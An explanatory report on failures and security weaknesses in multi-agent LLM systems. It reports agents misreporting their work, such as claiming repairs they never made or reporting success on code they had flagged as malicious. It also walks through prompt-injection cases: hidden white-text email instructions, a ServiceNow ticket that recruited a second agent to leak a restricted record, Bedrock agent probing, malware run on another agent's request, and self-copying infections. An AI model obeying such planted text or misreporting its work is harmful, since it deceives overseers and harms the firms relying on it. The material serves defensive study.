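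Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they offer few ways to be wrong. With four options, two models that guess wrong at random still agree a third of the time. But models also agree on wrong answers when there are more options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on over 12,000 questions, and every model got the same 160 wrong. Those questions had ten options each, yet on seven of them at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong for some of those seven, but that would hardly explain the Colombian results.

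### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 execution logs from seven multi-agent systems for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six experts studied 150 of the logs and based their failure categories on what they found rather than on a preset list. They revised the definitions until annotators working separately largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model that had matched the human labels 94% of the time in a test then labelled the full set.

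| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
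| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly |

Other works often cite shares from an earlier version, which had about 200 traces. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company, with agents acting as managers, programmers and testers. When asked to build the word game Wordle with a new random word each day and no fixed word list, it wrote a program with a fixed list. This is a failure of system design because the agents did not follow the task's requirements.

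In one example of misalignment, a supervisor agent in a system that operates phone apps told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor, and the login failed.

ChatDev wrote a chess program, but its reviewing agents made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. They didn't test the program against the rules of chess, and the finished game still had bugs.

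The phone agent's silence is much like the missing word "provisional", yet withholding information accounts for under 1% of the labelled failures. That may be because it is rare, or because an omission is hard to spot in a log. *MAESTRO* found that language models often disagree about the exact cause of a failure, so the shares of the three groups are safer to use than those of single modes. The shares also don't measure how much harm communication adds, because an agent working alone can also disobey its task or repeat a step, and the study has no single-agent traces for comparison.

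Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems. Clearer role instructions raised ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A new arrangement, in which agents kept revising the work until a senior agent confirmed that it addressed every review comment, raised the rate to 40.6%, but ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. A system for maths problems improved from 84.75% to 89.75% with better instructions, but only to 85.5% with a new arrangement.

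All seven systems ran inside one shared process, unlike a payments agent rented from another firm. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context. Some of the fourteen failure modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't occur among these agents. Others, such as failing to ask for clarification, get worse. There are also new failures, such as an agent never finding out that another could have done the job.

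### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* compares pairs of agents with a single agent on 652 tasks, each consisting of two features for the same piece of software. In a pair, each agent built one feature in its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. GPT-5 solved 315 tasks when one agent built both features and 183 in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 307 alone and 168 in pairs. The abstract reports an average loss of 30% from working in pairs, but the counts for all five models add up to a loss of about 46%.

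Pairs of agents that could exchange messages made fewer conflicting edits than pairs that couldn't, but they didn't complete significantly more tasks. In one case, two agents exchanged ten messages, over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One of them was adding an option that had to be off by default. The other agent reported that it was on, neither corrected this, and the task failed. Like the orchestrator in the refund case, they relied on a status message that nobody had compared with the original.

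The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for instance by reporting a change it had never made. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication itself, such as a direct question that got no answer. More messages alone would therefore probably not help with most of these failures.

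The agents couldn't look at each other's code, which makes the test harder than most office work needs to be. How a company organises a pair of agents also matters a lot. *Relic* (2026) repeated the comparison on 47 tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26 tasks and an ordinary pair solved 13, so pairing still halved the number solved, even with a stronger model. A pair using Relic, the coordination system that the paper introduces, solved 28. The two-task difference could easily be chance, so Relic appears to remove the loss but isn't shown to improve on a single agent.

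In a small CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Newer models may cope better with larger groups. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents plan physical tasks together, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable between two and four agents, while weaker models declined more sharply.

### One faulty agent in a group

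*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a group's results fell when one agent was made faulty on purpose. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Groups that passed work down a line lost 23.7 points out of 100, groups of equals lost 10.5, and groups with a leader 5.5. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for groups with a leader (12.1% and 9.2%), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The ranking also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that errors amplify least under an orchestrator.

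The likely reason is that the leader could compare several answers to the same question. The refund system also has a leader, but each of its agents does a different job, so the leader gets only one answer to each question. When a mistake occurs, the system therefore behaves more like a line of agents.

Huang and colleagues found that a fault in the agent that assigned the work harmed results more than a fault in the agent that carried it out, in both systems where they tested this.

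They also found that agents believed comments over code. In one example, the agents noticed a bug when the code had no comments, but accepted the same code once it contained a comment saying the bug "had been corrected". This kind of comment misled all six systems in the study. An attacker could plant such a comment, but agents can also make similar false claims themselves, as some did in CooperBench when they reported repairs they had never made.

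### Loops, deadlocks and overwritten records

Agents can also fail without getting any fact wrong, by passing the same work around in a loop. Suppose the records agent needs an invoice number that the supplier's email doesn't contain. The orchestrator asks the intake agent, gets the same summary as before, and forwards it, so the records agent asks again. Each message looks reasonable by itself, but every round uses more tokens.

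Repeating steps was the most common of the fourteen failure modes in Cemri and colleagues' data, at 15.7%, and not recognising when to stop accounted for another 12.4%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with agents in production, which includes runaway loops and unlimited retries. The problem therefore exists outside the laboratory, but the catalogue does not show how common it is. A cap on the number of rounds ends a loop, but somebody still has to finish the task, such as finding a missing invoice number.

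In a deadlock, two agents wait for each other and neither can continue. For example, the orchestrator might lock the supplier's shared file while it waits for an answer from the intake agent, which has to add a note to that file before it can answer. Both rules are sensible, and neither agent is faulty. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise between parts that all work as designed, so checking each part separately isn't enough. The A2A specification permits deadlocks. They can be hard to notice because they use no tokens and can look like a wait for a slow bank. A time limit can break a deadlock, but the agents may get stuck again if they restart in the same order.

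Conflicting writes are harder to notice because the work appears to finish. Suppose a supplier's file records 2,000 euros in refunds this year, and two copies of the orchestrator each handle a new refund. Both read the total of 2,000. One adds 1,840 and writes 3,840, then the other adds 500 to the 2,000 it read earlier and overwrites the total with 2,500. The correct total is 4,340 euros. If the company requires a person to approve totals above 4,000, nobody receives the approval request because the recorded total never passes that limit.

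Databases can prevent this by accepting a change only if the record hasn't changed since the agent read it. An ordinary shared text file has no such protection. Even software made for combining changes can miss a conflict, because it compares lines of text and not what they mean. In one CooperBench task, an agent rewrote a section where its partner had added functions. The merge reported no conflicts, but the merged code no longer contained those functions.

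### When a second agent catches the mistake

A second agent can also stop a mistake from spreading. Kim and colleagues found fewer factual errors when agents checked one another's results. Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of checks, telling every agent to challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In a line of three programming agents, one faulty member cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. Using both measures raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

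However, when no agent was deliberately faulty, the same measures raised the success rate only from 76.2% to 76.8%, so the reviewers fixed almost none of the failures. Some tasks may have been too hard for the model. But the result is also consistent with shared blind spots, since the reviewers caught errors that the researchers had inserted but missed the ones their own model tended to make.

So a useful checker has to differ from the agent it checks in a way that helps it catch mistakes. It can run on a different model, but access to different evidence probably helps more. In the refund case, a second agent that reads only the records agent's message would approve the payment, while one that opens the ledger entry would find the word "provisional".

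Fixed rules can do the checking instead of an agent. *Maat* (2026) proposes rules that run at each handover and test, for example, whether a message contains every required field. If the manufacturer required a "provisional or final" field for every charge, the records agent's reply would fail the test without anyone having to judge whether the refund was justified.

Checking also works better against a definite standard. Huang and colleagues found that agents often overlooked errors in more subjective work, such as translation, because it lacks strict standards of correctness. The check has to come before the payment, since correcting a mistake afterwards means asking the supplier for the money back.

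A checker can also introduce errors into correct work. If the independent checker in the five-step calculation turns 1% of the correct results into wrong ones, the chain's success rate falls from 95% to 91%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a case in which agents criticised one another's forecasts and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. The manufacturer would do better to have its checker cite the ledger entry behind each objection, so that the orchestrator can look at the entry instead of counting how many agents agree.

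## How a planted instruction moves from one agent to another

Suppose a dishonest supplier wants a refund that the manufacturer doesn't owe. It emails a complaint about a double charge and adds an instruction in white text on a white background, which a person won't notice but the intake agent will read. The instruction is for any agent that handles the email to report that the accounts department has already confirmed the claim. If the intake agent obeys, it includes the false confirmation in its summary. The orchestrator may then skip asking the records agent and tell the payments agent to pay.

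This is a second-order prompt injection, in which the agent that reads the planted instruction gets another agent to carry it out. The manufacturer kept outsiders' emails away from the payments agent to prevent this. The precaution still does some good, because the payments agent can only pay accounts on its list. A stranger would get nothing, but this supplier is on the list.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

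A language model receives the company's standing instructions, the task, emails and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of tokens. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and a customer's name separately, so the database stores the name without running it, even if it looks like a command. Developers mark where each part of a model's input begins and train models to give the company's instructions priority. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong part but doesn't rule it out. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, concludes that models can't reliably tell a developer's instructions from hostile input. Any agent that reads text from outsiders may therefore be vulnerable.

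Agents can't ignore every instruction in an email, because many are legitimate. For example, a supplier may ask the manufacturer to send future statements to a new address, and the intake agent should pass that request on. Whether a request is legitimate or an attack depends on whether the sender is allowed to make it, and the agent can't tell that from the wording alone.

### Requests from a colleague

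Messages between agents make the problem harder because most of them tell the recipient what to do. Paul and Nandy point out in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) that genuine and injected requests reach an agent through the same text channel. Filters at the edge of the system only check what comes in from outside, so they don't inspect that channel.

The planted text also changes on the way, because the first agent usually rewrites it as an ordinary work request and drops whatever looked suspicious, such as the white text or a demand for urgency. The second agent then gets a message from a known sender, with no sign that the request came from an outsider. Its own instructions probably require it to carry out requests from that sender.

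Separate research by Unit 42 describes "agent session smuggling", in which the attacker controls an agent instead of planting a document. With a document, the attacker gets one chance to deceive the reader, but a malicious agent lets them adapt to replies and build trust over several exchanges. According to Unit 42, developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with by default. The attack exploits this trust and doesn't depend on a flaw in A2A.

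### A ticket that recruited a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to record and handle IT problems and other internal requests. Now Assist is its set of AI agents. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for business software, described how he had used one Now Assist agent to recruit another.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised support tickets. The other could read, create and change records in many of the system's tables. He also created a user with very few rights, who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

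Costello filed a ticket as this user and put an instruction in its description field. The instruction told any agent that read the ticket to copy the contents of a second, restricted ticket into this one before doing anything else. It also said that an agent unable to do this could look for others that could.

When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agent read the description and treated the instruction as part of its task. It couldn't edit records, but Now Assist has a component that searches for a suitable agent when a task needs one, and the record agent was available. The record agent fetched the restricted ticket and wrote its contents into the user's ticket, where the user could read them.

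Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who started the conversation, here the administrator. The access rules worked as designed, since the user never opened the restricted ticket and the administrator was allowed to. Security researchers call a program like the record agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Three default settings let the first agent reach the second:

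- Both language models that a customer could choose for Now Assist supported agent discovery, the feature by which agents find one another.
- Now Assist put agents in the same channel into one team automatically, and agents in a team could call on each other.
- It marked every agent as discoverable when an administrator published it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

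According to AppOmni, the three defaults allow the attack only if the agents' tools also run without a person approving each action, which customers can set for each tool. A company that let the record agent work unsupervised may have considered only the tasks its own administrator would give it.

AppOmni reports that ServiceNow's security staff called the behaviour intended and updated the documentation to make it clearer. The reply is defensible in that each setting worked as designed. But publishing both agents also connected them, which AppOmni says customers often don't realise. AppOmni described the defaults in late 2025 and warned that model support for discovery may change, so a company using Now Assist should check all three settings in its own installation.

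AppOmni sells a product that detects such attacks, so it benefits from publicity about them. Costello configured the installation used in the demonstration, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often anyone tries it.

### The same kind of attack on Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42 tested Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, with an Amazon sample application for managing energy use. A supervisor (an orchestrator) directed three agents that handled consumption forecasts, solar panels and peak loads. All four ran on the same model, Amazon Nova Premier. The researchers kept Amazon's standard instructions and switched off Bedrock's guardrails, the filters that check text going into and out of an agent.

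The attacker in this test was an ordinary user typing into the application's chat window. The attacker first had to find out whether the application sent every request through the supervisor or used a router to send simple requests straight to a specialist. The next step was to find out which specialists existed. The supervisor was instructed not to disclose this, but it described the specialists' jobs when the attacker asked for a general overview of what the application could do.

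After that, the attacker could address a particular specialist by having the supervisor pass on a message word for word. The specialists described their instructions and listed their tools, including the inputs each tool expected. The solar panel agent also used a tool meant for solar faults it couldn't resolve to open a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and free credits.

Unit 42 then switched on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks, which stopped all of the attacks. The researchers found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

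### What the two cases say about filters

| | ServiceNow | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile text | A ticket that an administrator's agent read later | The attacker's own chat messages |
| Attack with the filter off | Not reported | Succeeded |
| Attack with the filter on | Succeeded | Failed |

These attacks don't show that Amazon's filter is better than ServiceNow's, because they differed in wording, route and what the attackers requested. Unit 42 referred to internal tools by name and insisted that the supervisor change nothing, which customers rarely do. Costello asked for information from one ticket to be put into another, which employees often do. Costello's request may be harder for any filter to recognise as an attack, because the only thing wrong with it is who made it.

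The ServiceNow case shows that switching protection on isn't always enough, though the Bedrock test shows that attacks are easy when it is off. Unit 42 wrote its Bedrock attacks for an application without the guardrail, so the test doesn't measure how well the guardrail would stop text written to get past it. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

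A filter that blocks most attacks can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If it misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who files 20 tickets has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past it. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from the ones that fail, so the true chance may well be higher.

### How often agents obey one another

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would run malware when the request came from different sources. They tried six versions of the attack on each of 18 models from mid-2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

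In one experiment, the user typed the hostile instruction. In another, an agent found it hidden in a document while answering an innocent question. In the third, an agent read the document but had no access to the computer's command line, so it had to ask a second agent that did.

The last column of this table is a count from the study's detailed results.

| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware at least once | Combinations of model and version that succeeded |
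|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| A hidden instruction in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable if the attack worked once, and they ran each of the six versions up to three times. The 100% figure that people tend to quote therefore doesn't mean that the models always obeyed. A model that obeyed in only one run out of ten would have an 85% chance of being called vulnerable over 18 independent runs.

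The source of the instruction made the most difference for models that usually refused it when it came from the document. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran none of the six versions from the document but five when another agent asked. Claude 4 Opus went from one to five. GPT-4o-mini ran all six in both cases, so using a second agent could not raise its count.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security rules to other agents, perhaps because safety training deals mainly with requests from people, but their experiment can't quite establish this. The user's prompt and the document both contained the command along with text urging the model to run it, some of it in capital letters or with numbers in place of letters. The second agent received only the command. It may have obeyed because the request came from an agent, or because the urging, the most suspicious part, was gone. To find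 out which, the researchers would have to give a model the same bare command from a user.

The distinction matters less to a company, because either way the first agent turns a request that a model might refuse into one it will probably carry out. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the second agent complies because the request comes from another agent, developers can train models to be warier of other agents. If it complies because it lacks context, it needs to know where the request came from.

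All the agents had very short instructions that asked them to work "efficiently and securely" but gave no detailed security rules. When an attack came through a document, users usually still got correct answers to their questions while the malware ran, so they would have had no reason to suspect anything.

An extra agent sometimes blocked the attack, but in these tests that depended more on what the second agent's tool could do than on which model the agent ran on. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. A user or a document could still smuggle in a second command with the computer's address. When the request came through another agent, all three models picked out only the address. But when the tool was a file-search program that can start other programs, the attack through a second agent worked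 on all three again.

### False error messages

A planted instruction can be disguised as an error message, as *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows. A user asks a multi-agent system to open a web page or file, and the agent that opens it finds a notice that access requires running a certain program. The agent reports this to the orchestrator as the result of its work. To complete the task, the orchestrator tells another agent to run the program, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

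The attack exploits orchestrators' ability to read an error report and try another approach. A system that gave up at the first error would be safer from the attack but would get less done.

The researchers tested the frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with four models from 2024. GPT-4o gives the clearest comparison. When a user asked directly for the malicious code, systems running on GPT-4o never ran it, and they refused outright 72% of the time. When the request was on a web page and disguised as an error, the attack succeeded 58% to 90% of the time, depending on the framework and the arrangement of the agents. The researchers also tried some older injection texts for comparison, and these almost never worked, so placing the text on a web page wasn't enough by itself.

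Across all models the range was much wider, from 2% for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 100% for one AutoGen arrangement with GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% for the five arrangements, but simple averages of its figures for each model are 48.5% to 76.5%. The individual results are therefore safer to use.

Several of the logs resemble the refund case, in which the word "provisional" was dropped. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write the malicious program. A second agent wrote its own version with a comment that it was dangerous and shouldn't be run, and a third ran it. One agent's refusal protects the company only if the other agents learn of it and act on it.

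Triedman and colleagues showed that these systems were vulnerable. They didn't try the false error message on a single agent with all the same tools, so their results don't show how much of the vulnerability came from having several agents.

Paul and Nandy found evidence that messages between agents aren't always the weakest point. They built a system of six agents for analysing financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, using 50 texts for each. The agents had instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for attacks through documents and other tool results and 19% for attacks typed in by a user.

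These rates are on the high side, because Paul and Nandy tried each attack on three models and reported the result for the model that did worst. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) were also old by the time the paper appeared. An outsider may also have to influence the first agent before influencing the second. If the 31% covers only the second step and the two steps are independent, the whole attack would succeed about 13% of the time (0.43 × 0.31). The rates in all three studies are better evidence of how the attacks work than of how often they would succeed against a current model.

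### Text that copies itself

In the ServiceNow case, the planted text stayed in the ticket and only a request reached the second agent. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) examines text that also tells each agent to copy it into its next message. The text contains a task for each kind of agent it may reach and a space where agents add the data they find. An agent with database access might add customer records, and a later agent that can write code might send them to the attacker.

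Lee and Tiwari tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the rates are out of date, but two of the findings are still useful. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, planted text rarely got past the second agent unless it included an instruction to copy it. Text with that instruction could travel further, but it succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history, because any agent that failed to pass it on stopped the spread.

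In systems with a shared history and more than three agents, data theft worked somewhat better when the planted instruction didn't ask agents to copy it, probably because they had one less task to get right.

Lee and Tiwari also measured how fast an infection spreads, using a simulated small town in which agents talked in random pairs and one started out infected. Each infected agent can infect at most one partner per turn, so the number infected can at most double each turn, and spreading to ten agents takes at least four turns. In the simulation, it took 4.7 turns on average with ten agents and about 10.7 with fifty, so five times as many agents took only a little over twice as long.

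That result depended on how the agents recalled memories. Each agent rated its memories by importance and recalled only the top few, and the planted text told agents to give it a high rating. Without that instruction, the infection soon died out. If office agents read the whole of a shared file every time, a planted line doesn't need a high rating to be read, so it could last as long as the file does.

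### Protocol pivoting

The attacks described so far stayed inside one product or framework. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, uses the term "protocol pivoting" for attacks that begin in one protocol and continue in another. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes four steps. An agent reads a planted instruction, uses an MCP tool on an internal service as a result, and hands a task to a second agent over A2A. The second agent then deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

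The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It describes the pattern but doesn't report a test of it. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, describes the reverse route, in which a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A and gains access to MCP tools.

Evidence from real products comes mostly from the press. According to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, on the French site Developpez, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, a French government IT department and the US federal government acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities within five months. In each case, an attacker could get one agent on the organisation's network to pass hostile instructions to others.

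The Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) gives severity scores for two of the flaws. The more serious, scored 8 out of 10, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. The tool could follow a redirect from a harmless-looking web address to one inside the company's network without properly checking where it led. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery, because an outsider gets the company's server to make a request that the outsider couldn't. Google fixed it by listing permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe addresses. The other flaw, scored 2.7, was in a tool from the security company Rapid7, which fixed it in September.

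Syed warns in a draft that a website's name can point to a public address when a tool checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the tool connects. The tool therefore has to check the address when it connects, and again after every redirect.

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects in the iXBT report that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems right about the cause, since every version that starts with planted text depends on an agent mistaking it for an instruction. The scores are consistent with his view because they rate flaws in individual tools, not the passing of instructions between agents. Google's fix stops its tool from reaching internal addresses, whichever agent makes the request, but an agent that has accepted a planted instruction can still pass it to another agent with a different tool.

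The term still helps engineers decide where to look. Suppose the manufacturer's intake agent reads the mailbox over MCP and the orchestrator hands refunds to the rented payments agent over A2A. After the dishonest supplier's email, the MCP log shows that an agent opened a message, and the A2A log shows a request for a refund to a known supplier. Both entries look normal, so an engineer would have to compare the refund request with the email, including its white text, to find out that the confirmation came from the supplier.

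## Identity and authority along a chain of agents

When the rented payments agent receives a refund request over A2A, it can verify that the manufacturer's orchestrator sent the request, but not who asked the orchestrator for the refund or whether that person had the right to ask.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a password or a secret key. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Delegation passes part of one party's authority to another, as when an accounts manager asks an assistant to pay one invoice. The assistant then acts for the manager, but only to pay that invoice.

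Delegation goes wrong among people too. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Alice lets Bob read a file. If Bob wants Carol to read it, he has to ask Alice, and if Alice is away, he will probably give Carol his login. Carol can then do everything Bob can, and the log records her actions as Bob's.

Users let agents log in with their credentials, which makes it hard to tell whether the user or the agent carried out an action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against this practice in August 2026, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

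### The confused deputy

Suppose a trainee and a manager in the manufacturer's accounts department can both give the orchestrator tasks. The trainee may approve refunds of up to 200 euros, and the manager up to 5,000. The payment firm doesn't know either of them. It has issued one login to the orchestrator and accepts refunds of up to 5,000 euros, because the manager sometimes needs to approve refunds that large.

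The trainee asks for a refund of 1,840 euros, and the orchestrator passes the request on. The payments agent authenticates the orchestrator, finds that the amount is below 5,000 euros and pays. Both checks worked as designed, but the refund is more than nine times the trainee's limit.

The payments agent is a confused deputy here, like the record agent in the ServiceNow case. This can happen without an attack on the system, and the trainee may not have known the limit.

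The right rule is that a request may do only what everyone along the chain may do. If *R*(*u*) is the set of actions open to the user and *R*(*a*₁) to *R*(*a*ₙ) are the sets open to each agent, then

permitted actions = *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*a*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*a*ₙ)

where ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in both sets. For the trainee, the limits are 200, 5,000 and 5,000 euros, so the request may spend 200. The payments agent can't apply this rule because it doesn't know *R*(*u*), or even who *u* is.

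The manufacturer could write the trainee's limit into the orchestrator's instructions. But the limit would then depend on a language model following them, and a planted email might cause it to ignore them. The payments agent would still have no way to detect that the limit had been exceeded.

### How A2ABreak searched the specification

Lotfi and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in version 1.0.0 of the A2A specification. They assumed that every participant, including the attacker, follows all the rules and recommendations and switches on every optional protection, such as signed agent cards. They counted a gap as a weakness only if a sequence of permitted steps led to harm, the harm violated one of the specification's own security goals, and no rule in the specification prevented it.

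The A2ABreak system uses language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) to turn the specification into 929 formal statements. Of these, 283 describe a state or a change of state, such as a task moving from "submitted" to "working". The system uses those 283 to build a finite-state machine, a map of every condition an exchange can be in and every step between them. Removing duplicates reduced the map from 38 states and 245 transitions to 37 states and 76 transitions. The models then search it for missing checks, such as a sensitive step that requires no permission. People review the results between stages, and a full run costs about $41 in model fees.

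The map seems to matter a good deal. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the specification and asked for attacks, it proposed nine in two runs. All nine failed the same verification, mostly because they included steps that the specification forbids.

With the map, five search runs produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because an existing rule prevented the attack. The reported precision of 73.3% is the share of the 15 distinct candidates that they confirmed, and it describes the automatic search. All 11 published weaknesses passed human review, but the reviewers were members of the research team, so an outside expert might still reject some.

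Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall (the share of real weaknesses that a method finds). With a precision of 73.3%, that score implies a recall of 100%. But nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses, so the recall can only refer to the candidates that the system itself proposed, and it doesn't show that the search found every weakness. On 14 other protocols with known maps, the system recovered 210 of 297 transitions, so it may well have missed some of A2A's transitions too.

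| Stage | Weakness | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Skill claims that nobody verifies | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Discovery | A gap in the rules on which signing keys to trust | Secrecy |
| Initiation | Contexts without an owner | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Execution | Live updates that continue after a client loses access | Secrecy |
| Execution | Results sent in pieces, with no check that the pieces are intact | Accuracy |
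| Execution | Simultaneous access that changes something between the check and its use | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Execution | Notification addresses that nobody verifies | Secrecy, availability |
| Interruption | Authorisation that grows beyond its original scope | Secrecy, accuracy |
| Interruption | Identity lost between agents | Secrecy |
| Interruption | Agents that delegate in a circle and wait for one another | Availability |
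| Interruption | No time limit on interrupted tasks | Availability |

The last two are the deadlocks that A2A permits. Lotfi and colleagues describe three of the others in detail and test each in a separate mathematical model. Each model included A2A's existing protections but allowed the attack until the researchers added their proposed repair.

### A context without an owner

A2A lets an agent group related tasks into a context, so that it can use what it learned in earlier ones. Suppose the payments agent keeps a context for the manufacturer's dealings with one supplier, including past refunds and approvals. Another customer of the payment firm could get into it as follows:

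1. The other customer logs in with its own valid credentials.
2. It sends a message that contains the ID of the manufacturer's context but no task ID.
3. The payments agent checks whether the context and the task belong together. The message names no task, so the check passes.
4. The payments agent opens a new task in the manufacturer's context and answers the stranger with the help of the manufacturer's history.
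5. The stranger's message becomes part of that history and can influence the answers the manufacturer gets later.

The specification ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. The danger is limited because an attacker needs to know the context's ID, and a long random ID is practically impossible to guess. But the specification also allows agents to accept IDs that clients choose, and a client might choose a predictable one, such as a supplier number.

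Lotfi and colleagues propose that the agent record who created each context and reject anyone else who tries to use it, unless the creator has agreed to share it. The payment firm could probably build this check into its own software without waiting for the protocol to require it.

### Identity lost between agents

A2A messages don't identify the user. Each agent uses the connection to identify its caller, and that identification applies only to that connection. This is enough when two agents deal with each other, but not in a delegation chain, where each agent passes work to the next.

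Suppose the payments agent uses a third agent, at a bank, and an attacker has taken control of the payments agent.

1. The manager logs in to the orchestrator and asks for a refund.
2. The orchestrator logs in to the payments agent as itself and sends the request. The manager's identity goes no further.
3. The payments agent passes the transfer to the bank's agent, which needs a credential and sets the task to "authorisation required".
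4. That status travels back to the orchestrator without any indication of which agent needs the credential or for whom.
5. The orchestrator forwards the request to the manager, to whom it looks like a request from the company's own orchestrator.
6. The manager obtains the credential and sends it down the chain. The payments agent passes it on but keeps a copy for later use.

The credential's issuer knows no more than the manager, because A2A doesn't provide information about who started the request or how many agents it has passed through. The specification has a rule about protecting credentials, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that nobody can enforce it in a longer chain, because the protocol never identifies the agent that should receive the credential.

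### Skill claims that nobody verifies

Suppose the manufacturer wants to check its supplier contracts against a new law and finds an agent whose card falsely lists legal review as a service. The orchestrator logs in and sends the contracts. The agent copies them, makes up a plausible report and marks the task "completed". It never breaks a rule of the protocol, so nothing raises an error, and other agents may then use the report.

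Signing the card wouldn't help, because the dishonest company really did publish it. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that an independent body sign a statement, valid for a limited period, that a particular agent has a particular skill. A client would have to check this statement before delegating anything sensitive. That would make false claims harder to publish, but the statement covers the agent's ability, not what it actually does with the contracts.

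### The maintainers' response

All eleven weaknesses are gaps in a specification. Lotfi and colleagues didn't attack any company's running system, and they report no case in which someone else did. A careful developer can close some of the gaps in a particular product, but following the specification exactly isn't enough to make a product safe.

The researchers told the project's maintainers about the two weaknesses they consider most severe, ownerless contexts and lost identity, and proposed fixes. The A2A Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with the researchers on the specification.

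There is little sign of a new protocol version so far. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed version 1.0.0 on 2 November. That is fairly weak evidence, because the connector took until August to adopt a version released in March.

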